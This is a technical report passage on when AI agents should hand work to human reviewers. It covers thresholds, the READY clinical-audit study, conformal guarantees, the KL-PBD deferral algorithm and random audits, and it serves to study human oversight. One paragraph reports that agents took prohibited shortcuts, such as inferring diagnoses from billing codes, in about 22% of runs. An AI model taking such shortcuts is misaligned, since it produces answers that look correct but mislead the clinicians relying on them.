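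DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested only decisions with two possible outcomes and assumed that everyone knows the costs. In customer support, many replies are possible, and the cost of a bad one is often unclear. The study's fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, is a small example of where a single accuracy figure isn't enough. The dilemmas had no correct answer to predict, and the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, almost regardless of the figure they received. A system that relied on a score alone would need a separate rule for such cases.

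Neither experiment used operators' feedback. Alves and Vermeersch could grade 75,000 training answers automatically because each question came with a reference answer. Support messages don't come with one, so a bank would have to train the same kind of score on operators' verdicts. Operators reject some answers over taste and accept others because they miss mistakes. The score would then learn to predict what operators accept, and neither experiment shows how much of its lead over the other scores would remain.

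## Proving a threshold good enough before launch: the READY clinical-audit study

A score that ranks answers well still needs a threshold, and a threshold that worked on past cases may have done so partly by luck. READY, which Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI published in September 2026, is a procedure for testing this before launch. An organisation sets a reliability target, and READY searches for the cheapest division of work between an AI agent and human reviewers that meets the target, then tests that division on fresh cases. The target covers all the work, including the part that people do, whereas T-Tech's target of 0.9 applies only to what its software executes.

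*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test cases, which apply each of 25 audit questions to 30 hospital patients. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, applies the published medical criteria and states its confidence in its answer. It can answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". The last two can be correct answers, so they are not the same as handing the case over. Any answer goes to a clinician if the agent's confidence is below the threshold. READY calls this kind of rule an oversight policy.

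### Reliability of the agent and the reviewer together

Suppose an agent keeps 700 of 1,000 cases and is right on 84% of them, or 588. Reviewers take the other 300 and get 90% right, or 270. Together they get 858 cases right, so the reliability of the whole arrangement is 85.8%. In general, if $c$ is coverage, $a$ the accuracy of the accepted work and $a_h$ the success rate of human review, then

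$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h.$$

The same formula can be written as

$$R = a_h - c\,(a_h - a).$$

If accepted work is less accurate than reviewed work, the bracket is positive, and reliability is below $a_h$ whenever the agent keeps any cases. Moving the threshold changes $c$ and $a$, but it can't raise $R$ above $a_h$. In the example, $R$ reaches 90% only if people review every case, and going higher would require more accurate reviewers.

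The ceiling disappears if the agent's most confident answers are more accurate than the reviewers'. If an agent keeps 40% of cases and gets 97% of them right, and reviewers assumed to be right 90% of the time handle the rest, overall reliability is 92.8%. In the clinical audits, Chatrath and colleagues report that accepted answers stayed below 90% accuracy at every level of coverage they observed. Under the same assumption about reviewers, automation there could save money but couldn't be more reliable than full review.

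### Choose, freeze, test

The researchers split the 750 cases at random into two halves of 375 and used the same split for all 16 agents. On the first half, they looked for the threshold with the lowest total review cost that met the target with a margin of five percentage points, so a target of 76% required an estimated reliability of at least 81%. If every review costs the same, this is the threshold that sends the fewest cases to review. They then applied the threshold, unchanged, to the second half.

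Each agent had to work through the cases only once. The decision to accept its answer or hand the case over comes after the agent has finished, so the researchers could try any threshold on the saved answers.

Claude Sonnet 5's threshold accepted 264 of the 375 fresh cases, and 221 of those answers (83.7%) were right. These counts follow from the published percentages. The true accuracy on cases of this kind could be lower, since 264 cases are only a sample. The test therefore uses the 95% lower confidence bound, which is the lowest true accuracy at which a result at least this good would still happen one time in 20. For 221 out of 264, the bound is about 79.5%. Bounds calculated this way exceed the true accuracy at most one time in 20.

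With 79.5% as the accuracy of accepted work, the formula gives 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 82.6%. This is above 76%, so Sonnet 5 qualifies. (The calculation treats the 29.6% share of reviewed cases as exact, although the methods section promises to allow for its variation. Allowing for it would barely change the result.)

### Results for 16 agents

All figures in the table are percentages. The second column comes from the first half of the cases, and the next three come from the second half. The last column is the lowest reviewer success rate at which the frozen threshold would still qualify.

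| Agent | Accuracy without review | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7 | 10.9 | 76.2 | 72.5 | fails at any rate |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7 | 21.3 | 84.3 | 81.1 | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 22.4 | 83.9 | 80.7 | 69.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5 | 29.6 | 85.6 | 82.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1 | 32.5 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 74.1 |
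| MiniMax M3 | 66.4 | 33.9 | 80.9 | 77.7 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.8 | 37.1 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.7 | 38.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.4 | 38.7 | 84.7 | 81.8 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 82.8 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9 | 41.6 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.5 | 44.0 | 83.9 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5 | 49.1 | 85.0 | 82.2 | 77.3 |
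| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4 | 61.9 | 87.4 | 85.1 | 75.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.9 | 67.7 | 86.0 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.0 |

Fifteen of the 16 agents qualified, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only because people reviewed all its work.

Sonnet 5 costs more to run than GPT-5.4 on the benchmark, averaging $0.92 per case compared with $0.73, but it needs fewer clinician reviews. If a review costs $30, the total is about $9.80 per case with Sonnet 5 and $12.49 with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 is cheaper overall whenever a review costs more than about $2.

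However, the two agents were equally accurate only in the first half. In the second half, Sonnet 5 was right on about 75% of cases and GPT-5.4 on about 69%, and over all 750 cases Sonnet 5 was almost three points ahead. In *Introducing READY*, Scale AI's summary of the study, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu therefore exaggerate when they describe the pair as having identical benchmark scores. The comparison of review shares still makes sense, because the researchers set both thresholds in the half where the agents tied.

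GLM-5.2 had the lowest review share and an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target. It still failed because its lower bound, 72.5%, was below the target. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers, since they would have handled only 41 of the 375 cases, and getting all 41 right would have raised the bound to only about 74%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro output only five distinct confidence values, so there were few possible thresholds. Only the one that sent every case to review reached 81% in the first half. This was partly bad luck. For an easier target of 71%, the procedure had chosen a threshold that sent 33.6% of cases to review. In the second half, that threshold had a lower bound of 80.8%, which would have passed the 76% test.

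The same is true of Sonnet 5, whose threshold for the 71% target sent only 12.0% of cases to review and had a lower bound of 78.3%. The procedure selected the 29.6% in the table, but less review would have worked. A hospital would still need a third set of cases before switching to the 12.0% threshold, because a threshold picked after seeing the second half may have done well there by luck, which the test is meant to exclude.

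A rule based on answer type did slightly better than confidence alone. It sent every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" answer to review and applied a confidence threshold only to the yes and no answers. Across the targets, it required review of 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for the plain threshold, although the researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Those two types of answer were right only 49.3% of the time, against 75.7% for yes and no. Chatrath and colleagues object that the rule would keep sending such answers to review even if agents got better at them, but rechecking it now and then should be enough to address that.

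### Why the margin matters so much

The researchers repeated the procedure for each combination of 31 targets and 16 agents, producing 496 oversight policies. With the five-point margin, 95% of the policies qualified, compared with 46% without it.

The READY study explains the margin as protection against selection bias. When someone tries many thresholds on one set of cases and keeps the cheapest that passes, that threshold has usually benefited from a little luck and does worse on new cases. But most of the margin is needed for a simpler reason. In the table, the lower bound is between 2.3 and 3.7 points below the estimate for every agent that automated anything, so a threshold that hit exactly 76% on new cases would fail every time, even with no selection bias.

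Testing on 1,500 fresh cases instead of 375 would roughly halve the gap, so the organisation could use a smaller margin and send fewer cases to review. The review work saved might soon exceed the work of labelling another thousand cases.

Xue and colleagues write in Scale AI's summary that a target of about 85% drives every system to full human review. The margin also helps explain this result. Adding five points to 85% gives 90%, the success rate assumed for reviewers, so hardly anything short of full review could pass the first stage. On the fresh cases, Sonnet 5's estimated reliability was above 85% with 29.6% of cases in review. The study had too few cases to prove 85% reliability with that much automation, but it didn't show that the agents can't reach it.

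A high pass rate isn't necessarily a good sign either, because an oversight policy that reviews everything qualifies if the reviewers are good enough. A higher target can also be easier to pass. GLM-5.2 failed at 71% and 76% but passed at 80%, because the higher target forced the procedure to choose a stricter threshold, which sent 37.6% of cases to review. The review share and the lower bound are both more informative than whether a policy qualified.

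### The reviewer nobody measured

The success rate of 90% for human review is an assumption. No clinician reviewed the cases that the thresholds handed over.

The benchmark offers some indirect evidence. Three AI models voted on the correct answer to each case, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. Chatrath and colleagues then asked clinicians to judge a sample of 75 cases. Their verdicts matched the models' majority in 64 of the 70 cases that had a majority (91%). This seems to support the assumption, but the clinicians received reports from all three models and didn't have to search the records themselves.

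The cases that an agent hands over are also likely to be harder than average. In the sample, clinicians agreed with the majority on all 46 cases where the models were unanimous, but on only 18 of the 24 (75%) where the models split two to one. Two clinicians who independently judged the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them. A success rate of 75% or 80% on handed-over cases is therefore quite possible.

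According to the last column of the results table, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GPT-5.6 Luna would no longer qualify with their frozen thresholds if reviewers were right 80% of the time. At 75%, only five agents would qualify. Choosing new thresholds for less accurate reviewers mostly means sending them more cases. When the assumed accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases in review rises from 53.0% to 76.3%.

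Reviewers may do worse still if they see the agent's answer first. Of the 111 cases that Sonnet 5 handed over, it had answered about 61 correctly and 50 incorrectly. A reviewer who kept every correct answer would have to fix 39 of the 50 wrong ones to reach 90% accuracy.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that suggests how hard this could be. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

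If Sonnet 5's reviewers kept 95% of its correct answers and fixed its wrong ones at those rates, the very experienced reviewers would be right on about 73% of the handed-over cases and the inexperienced ones on about 61%. Sonnet 5 needs 67.7% to qualify, so it would pass with the first group and fail with the second. These figures are only a rough warning, because the experiment used a different task and a simulated AI that was right on the first ten images, which may have made the radiologists too trusting. A hospital could measure its own clinicians' accuracy by having them review a few hundred handed-over cases, some with the agent's answer hidden.

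### One hospital, old records and equal errors

The READY paper calls its mix of cases natural, but the benchmark's designers balanced the cases whose answers were likely to be yes, no or indeterminate, and they warn against treating the mix as typical of hospitals. If a real audit has more straightforward cases, the agent's accuracy and the best threshold will differ. All the records also come from a single medical centre.

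Both halves of the data contain the same 25 questions, so the test measures how a threshold performs on new patients but not on new questions. A hospital that adds a 26th question can't assume that its old threshold still holds, because difficulty varied widely between questions. The 16 agents' average accuracy was 91.7% on the easiest question and 37.1% on the hardest.

An audit of old records is also unusually easy to test, because the patient's record doesn't change in response to the agent. In customer support, the customer's next message depends on what the software has just said, so the timing of the operator's takeover affects the rest of the conversation. A company can't tell from saved chats what would have happened under a different threshold, so it would have to try each threshold in live traffic or in a simulation. Chatrath and colleagues leave large-scale tests of this kind to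 future work.

The study counts every error equally, so missing a kidney injury counts the same as calling a clear case ambiguous. READY lets an organisation add a limit on severe losses, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, but the clinical study doesn't use one. With 375 test cases, that average would be calculated from about four cases.

The researchers also tried a stricter definition of success, which required the agent to avoid prohibited shortcuts, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone. The agent took such a shortcut in about 22% of all runs. Under this definition, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%, and at the 76% target both Gemini Flash models had to send every case to review. The paper's text states that Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 became impossible to deploy, but its results table shows both qualifying, with 41.6% and 46.9%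 of cases in review.

### Guarantees without a separate test set

READY uses half its cases to choose a threshold and the other half to test it. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) does both with the same cases. The user picks a maximum error rate and a list of candidate thresholds. For each candidate, the method assumes that threshold's error rate is too high, then checks whether the data contradict this assumption strongly enough to reject it.

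Testing more thresholds raises the chance that an inadequate one will pass by luck. One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a mistake among them, so that with ten thresholds and an overall limit of 5%, each must pass at 0.5%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses this correction to choose when a language model should abstain. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

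Another remedy is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. In the invented table of 1,000 bank suggestions from the section on T-Tech, operators accepted 194 of 200 at τ = 0.95, 332 of 350 at 0.90 and 500 of 550 at 0.80. The 95% lower bounds on precision are about 94%, 92.5% and 88.6%. With a target of 90%, the first two pass and the third fails, so the bank should start with τ = 0.90 and a coverage of 35%. Judging by the raw precision of 90.9% at τ = 0.80, the bank would have concluded that it could automate 55%.

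*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a different guarantee, which limits the expected loss on the next case. If the loss is 1 when the system acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise, the method picks the lowest threshold τ that satisfies

$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled cases, $k(\tau)$ the number of wrong answers the system would have accepted among them, and α the limit. With 375 cases and a limit of 10%, the system can accept at most 36 wrong answers, because 37 ÷ 376 is 9.8% and 38 ÷ 376 is 10.1%.

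This guarantee limits mistakes as a share of all cases, including those handed over. A system that decides half the cases itself and gets 20% of them wrong satisfies a 10% limit, so a bank that wants 90% precision needs a different guarantee. The basic method can't provide it, because it requires a loss that never rises when the threshold does, and precision sometimes falls as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to losses without this property.

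The two guarantees also differ in how well they protect a company against an unlucky sample. *Learn then Test* keeps the error rate within the limit for, say, 95% of the samples a company might draw. Conformal risk control keeps only the average error rate within the limit, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this average covers possible samples as well as future cases. The error rate can therefore exceed the limit for more than 5% of samples, as long as lower rates for the others keep the average within it.

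Both methods work even if the confidence scores are uncalibrated or the model is poor, though a poor model gets low coverage. They do require future cases to resemble the labelled ones. *Learn then Test* assumes independent cases from one unchanging source. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. A new kind of bank account or a change in refund rules violates both assumptions, and so does a threshold that affects which cases get labels later. READY has the same limitation. No guarantee based on the old questions would have prevented the drop in precision that Alves and Vermeersch found on new datasets.

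Cases may not be independent even when nothing changes. If 550 suggestions come from 110 chats, one misunderstood customer may account for several of the errors, and the sample contains less information than 550 independent cases would. Chatrath and colleagues recommend treating each customer or patient as one unit when calculating the bound. For a support system, this means sampling customers and keeping all of each customer's actions together.

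The guarantees also depend on accurate labels. If operators approve enough wrong suggestions to push measured precision above the target, *Learn then Test* can certify a system whose true precision is too low.

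## Learning the threshold when only handed-over cases are checked

A company without labelled cases for a test before launch has to learn the threshold while the system runs. It gets a label when the software hands an action to an operator, whose decision shows whether the action was acceptable. Nobody checks the actions the software executes itself, so automating a case means losing its label. Researchers call this selective feedback. The feedback is also delayed, because a queued case has no label until an operator reaches it.

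### How a lucky start becomes permanent

Suppose a bank automates a band of scores once the band's observed accuracy reaches 90%, and one band is only 80% accurate. Operators check the first five cases in that band and all five are right, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. The observed accuracy is 100%, so the software starts executing every action in the band. From then on, one action in five is wrong, but operators no longer check the band, so its observed accuracy stays at 100%.

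The opposite mistake, underestimating a band's accuracy, corrects itself. If another band is 95% accurate, there is a 23% chance that at least one of its first five cases is wrong. The observed accuracy is then 80% or less, so operators keep checking the band. Each check adds a label, so the observed accuracy rises towards 95% and automation begins a little late.

The two mistakes also differ in how much they waste and for how long. By the cost rule, a 90% threshold means that one error is as bad as ten checks. Automating the 80% band saves one check per case but causes errors as bad as two checks on average, and this loss continues for as long as the system runs. Checking the 95% band wastes half a check per case, and only until the average recovers.

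A somewhat larger first sample doesn't solve the problem. With ten cases, the chance that the 80% band reaches 90% rises to 38%, because nine right out of ten is now enough. It falls to 21% with 20 cases and 5% with 50. Even with 50 cases in each, a bank with twenty such bands would expect to automate one of them by mistake, and more than one if it checked the average after every new case instead of once.

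### KL-PBD, step by step

Saketos and colleagues designed KL-PBD (Kullback–Leibler pessimistic Bellman deferral), an algorithm that acts on a cautious estimate of accuracy instead of the raw average. Kullback–Leibler is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The algorithm takes the model's answer and confidence level as given and learns how reliable each level is.

When a case arrives, KL-PBD first updates its records with any reviews that experts have finished. Say that experts have reviewed $N$ cases at a given confidence level and found a share $\hat h$ of the answers right. The algorithm then finds the lowest accuracy $q$ that is still reasonably compatible with those reviews, meaning the lowest $q$ for which

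$$N \cdot \text{kl}(\hat h, q) \le \log T + \log\log T, \qquad \text{kl}(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Here $T$ is the total number of cases in the run. The kl term is zero when $q$ equals $\hat h$ and grows as $q$ moves away from it, so a larger $N$ keeps $q$ closer to the observed share. With no reviews, the estimate is zero.

For a run of 100,000 cases, the right-hand side is about 14. Five right answers out of five then give a lower estimate of only 6%. If every review finds a right answer, the estimate reaches 90% after 133 reviews. For a band that is really 95% accurate, reaching 90% takes about 835 reviews. Each wastes the equivalent of half a check, for a total loss of roughly 420 checks. This is a large loss, but automating the 80% band by mistake would lose the equivalent of 10,000 checks over 10,000 cases.

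Next, KL-PBD computes $M(b)$, the marginal cost of deferring a case when $b$ cases are already waiting, including the added congestion. It does this by working backwards from the end of the run and finding the lowest-cost choice for every possible queue length.

Finally it compares the two costs. If $\underline{h}$ is the lower estimate and $c_w$ the cost of a wrong answer, it defers when

$$c_w(1-\underline{h}) > M(b), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \underline{h} < \tau(b) = 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_w}.$$

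This caution sometimes makes KL-PBD accept an answer that it would have deferred if it had used the true accuracies. Low accuracy estimates for every level imply that many future cases will need an expert, which raises the calculated penalty for adding to the queue. Saketos and colleagues had to bound this effect in their proof, and it is small.

### How the threshold falls as the queue grows

In the main tests, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round, and the queue holds at most eight. For the last case of a run, the marginal cost of deferral then works out as

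$$M(b) = 0.25 + \frac{0.03}{0.35}\,(b + 0.65).$$

The expert averages about 2.9 rounds per case, so each case already in the queue adds about 0.086 to the penalty for deferring another.

| Cases already waiting | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 (full) | the system must act |

An answer with a 50% chance of being right goes to the expert if two cases are waiting and straight to the user if three are. Earlier in a run, the thresholds are no higher than these, because sending the expert an extra case can also delay cases that haven't arrived yet.

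Faster experts raise the threshold. In a simulation that penalized an error eight times as heavily as a review, the average threshold rose from 27% when the expert had a one-in-five chance of finishing a case in each round to 87.5% when the expert finished every case immediately. With the same model, the share of users who got a correct answer rose from 77% to 99%. A company can therefore improve its answers by hiring operators as well as improving its software.

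Congestion also slows learning. When Saketos and colleagues raised the penalty for waiting a hundredfold in another simulation, KL-PBD deferred less and collected about 11,000 labels from 50,000 cases instead of about 25,000.

### The regret bounds

Regret is the extra cost of having to learn. It is the difference between the algorithm's total cost and that of the best policy for someone who knows every level's true accuracy from the start and faces the same queue. With $K$ confidence levels, Saketos and colleagues prove two bounds for KL-PBD:

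$$R_T = \tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{KT}\big) \quad \text{in the worst case, and} \quad R_T = O\!\left(\frac{K\log T}{\gamma}\right)$$

if every level's accuracy is at least $\gamma$ away from the thresholds (exact ties don't matter, since either choice then costs the same). The tilde means that the first bound leaves out logarithmic factors.

Under the worst-case bound, regret grows roughly tenfold when the number of cases grows a hundredfold, so the average regret per case falls to about a tenth. When there is a clear gap, regret grows even more slowly. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. The raw average does not guarantee that regret per case will fall, because once it automates a band by mistake, every later case in that band adds the same loss.

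When a band is only a quarter of a percentage point from the threshold, it is almost impossible to tell which side it is on, but getting it wrong does very little harm. In a simulation with ten levels and 200,000 cases, regret was 250 when every level was a quarter of a point from the threshold, 1,596 at about two points and 235 at fifteen. A bank therefore has little reason to use reviews to find out whether a band is 89.8% or 90.2% accurate.

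### Tests with Qwen models

Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm with small Qwen models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics problems (NuminaMath) and multiple-choice questions from medical exams (MedMCQA). The model answered each question 20 times. They took its most common answer as its response and the share of the 20 answers that matched it as the confidence score. They used the answer key in place of an expert and simulated the expert's working speeds.

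The table gives the average regret over 100 runs of 100,000 cases each. A regret of 100 is equivalent to 100 extra wrong answers.

| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Raw average | Score taken at face value | KL-PBD+ ignoring the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 71 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 4,985 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 5,248 |
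| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 2,228 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 21,540 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 21,832 |

KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant, replaces the fixed 14 or so with the logarithm of the ratio of cases that have arrived at a level to cases that experts have labelled there. Its margin is narrow while experts check nearly everything and widens as unchecked cases accumulate. With a fixed threshold of 90% and five right answers out of five, the ninth case to arrive would go back to an expert. The regret bounds apply to KL-PBD, not KL-PBD+, but KL-PBD+ did better in all six tests.

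In two of the six tests, using the score directly as an estimate of accuracy led to a lower loss than learning with KL-PBD, because the score was already a fair guide. It was a poor guide on the medical questions. When all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right 79% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 68%, and using the score directly led to 14 to 26 times the loss of KL-PBD.

The raw-average method's results depend heavily on luck, which its averages don't show. In a further test on NuminaMath with another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the method's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across the 100 runs. The runs that sent fewer cases to the expert did worse, as the five-case example suggests. A company gets only one run, so the spread matters more to it than the average.

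The last column shows KL-PBD+ with the queue left out of its calculations. This version did reasonably well for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time and few cases needed the expert. In the other tests, it kept adding cases to a crowded queue. Saketos and colleagues also varied the expert's speed, using Qwen3-4B on 50,000 medical questions. When the expert finished every case at once, the two versions had the same regret, 42. When the expert had only a one-in-five chance of finishing a case in each round, regret was 36 with the queue in the calculations and 8,605 without it.

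That comparison somewhat overstates the algorithm's advantage, because few managers would keep sending cases to a full queue. A simpler rule, with a fixed limit on queue length for each confidence level, had a regret of 1,231 at the slow speed even though it assumed the scores were accurate. A company that doesn't want to use KL-PBD could get much of the benefit from a rule like that.

Nobody has tested KL-PBD in a live business. It assumes that experts are always right, that each level's accuracy never changes, and that the company knows the costs of errors, reviews and waiting. If operators approve wrong suggestions, the estimated accuracy will approach their acceptance rate rather than the true one.

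### When reviewers are too few to check everything

Content moderation has the same problem on a larger scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. In their model, the software immediately keeps or removes each post and decides whether to queue it for review. Reviewers can label only queued posts.

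Moderation systems typically send a post to review if its estimated harmfulness lies between two fixed cutoffs. Lykouris and Weng's rule instead weighs the harm a review could be expected to prevent against the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulation of a platform whose staffing switched between nine reviewers and two, this rule came close to the theoretical benchmark. Rules that ignored the current queue did much worse, including one that accounted for changes in traffic and staffing.

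They also found that software can fail to learn even if it leans towards human review whenever it has few labels, much as KL-PBD does. They tested this in another simulation with two types of post. Posts of the first type were equally likely to be harmful or harmless and stayed relevant for a long time. Posts of the second type were harmful 95% of the time but stayed relevant for only a tenth as long. The reviewers always worked on the longer queue, which was always the one for the first type. In 100,000 periods they didn't review a single post of the second type, so the software never learned that it should remove nearly all of them.

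Lykouris and Weng's solution is a second queue that reviewers serve first. When the software can't yet determine whether a type of post is harmful on average, it adds one post of that type to this queue, which holds at most one post at a time. They prefer this to setting reviewers aside for labelling, because a fixed team can't adjust to traffic and may waste capacity. A bank could use the same idea for a rare, low-stakes issue that reviewers would otherwise always pass over for more urgent cases. Lykouris and Weng, too, assume perfect reviewers and stable data.

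The threshold is easier to learn when the system can observe its failures. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, model a service in which a chatbot tries every task first and the tasks it can't resolve go to a human queue. Automating a task therefore provides feedback instead of preventing it. They prove a regret bound of about $K\sqrt{T}$ and test their method on synthetic data. Customer support only partly fits this model, because the system can't distinguish a customer who gives up without saying so from one who got an answer.

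### When accuracy changes after automation begins

Suppose operators check 1,000 cases in a band and find 97% of them right, so the bank automates the band. Then the bank changes its refund rules, and the band's accuracy drops to 70%. No new labels arrive, so KL-PBD's estimate doesn't change. KL-PBD+ would in principle start handing over the band's cases again, but with so many good labels on record and a threshold of 90%, this would happen only after several billion billion more cases.

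Pearson, Alves and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that changes in the data impair learned deferral, and that a system should switch between policies according to its uncertainty rather than rely on one. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study how a system should switch when reviewers are also scarce. When the software becomes less reliable, errors are more likely, so there is reason to hand over more cases, but if the drop lasts, the extra cases fill the queue. They prove that the system should hand over more as long as the added harm from errors outweighs the added harm from congestion. This favours keeping the queue short in normal times, so that operators have room for extra cases when reliability drops.

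No threshold can make up for a shortage of operators. Suppose operators can check 300 cases a day, and safety requires them to check 200 on a normal day and 600 on a day when the software is unreliable. If one day in ten is unreliable, they need to check 240 a day on average, and the backlog eventually clears. If three days in ten are unreliable, the average is 320. Unless the company then adds operators or takes on fewer cases, either the queue will grow without end or the system will have to automate cases that it shouldn't.

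Wang and Rachev tested their policy on a simulated content moderation system. They assume that the system can tell when its reliability has dropped, and suggest detecting this with statistical tests on incoming cases. Such tests could detect questions about a new product, but not the change in refund rules, because customers would keep asking the same questions. Detecting that the old answers had become wrong would require new verdicts on automated cases.

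### Random audits

The most direct way to get those verdicts is to send operators a random share of the cases that the software would have handled alone. In the 80% band, auditing one case in twenty means that after 400 cases, operators have checked 20 and found about four errors. Counting the first five checks, the software was right in about 21 of 25 cases, or 84%, so the band returns to review. By then the software has executed about 76 wrong actions. Auditing one case in five would produce the same evidence after 100 cases and about 16 wrong actions, so it makes sense to audit heavily when automation begins and less later.

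An audit that finds no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is 1%, the probability of finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. When an audit finds no errors, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors to about 2.6%.

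A precision target of 90% can take far fewer cases to confirm, since 29 without an error are enough to put the upper limit on the error rate below 10%. But a system with an acceptable error rate of 5% would get through 29 cases without an error only 23% of the time. In 300 cases it would make about 15 errors, which puts the upper limit at about 7.6%, low enough to show that the system meets the target.

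These limits apply to the group that the bank samples from. If 300 audited cases come equally from ten clusters of issues, each cluster has 30, and finding no errors in a cluster shows only that its error rate is below about 9.5%. A bank that wants more certainty about risky clusters can audit them more heavily, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose it audits 100 of 5,000 high-scoring actions and finds one error, and audits 100 of 1,000 borderline actions and finds 12. The raw error rate is 6.5%. But each audited high-scoring action represents 50 actions and each audited borderline action represents only 10, so the estimated error rate for all 6,000 is (50 + 120) ÷ 6,000, or 2.8%.

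Audits also have to include busy hours. If the threshold falls as the queue grows, the software makes its least certain decisions when operators have the least time to check them. Skipping audits at those times would make automation look more accurate than it is. Operators can review the sampled cases once the queue is shorter, though by then they can only correct mistakes.

Under the theory behind KL-PBD, permanent audits are wasteful. Auditing 1% of 100,000 cases at Saketos and colleagues' prices would cost up to 250, more than KL-PBD's entire regret in three of the six tests. One of the methods they compared it with forced random reviews at a declining rate, which fell to 2% by the 10,000th case and 0.6% by the 100,000th. Letting the rate keep falling makes sense if accuracy never changes, but a bank's products and rules do change, so its audit rate has to stay above zero.

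### Final checks and periodic full review

In a final human check, like the one in T-Tech's calibration stage, operators judge every session. This is less useful for setting a threshold than an audit of single actions, because a rejected closing doesn't show which earlier action went wrong, or whether any did. It also takes operators' time in every session, however reliable the software has become.

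T-Tech returns a cluster to copilot mode when its monitoring finds a problem. A bank could also do this on a schedule, which would catch errors that its monitoring misses. A week of full review each quarter would produce labels for every band, but a fault that appeared just after one review could last twelve weeks until the next. Operators would also struggle with the load, because if the software normally takes 55% of critical actions without review, full review more than doubles the number they have to check.

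Keeping a random 2% of customers in copilot mode at all times would spread out the same work. It would add about one check for every hundred actions, and operators would judge each action during a real conversation. Labels reflecting a new refund rule would start arriving the day it took effect, although it might still take weeks to collect enough of them for a small cluster.
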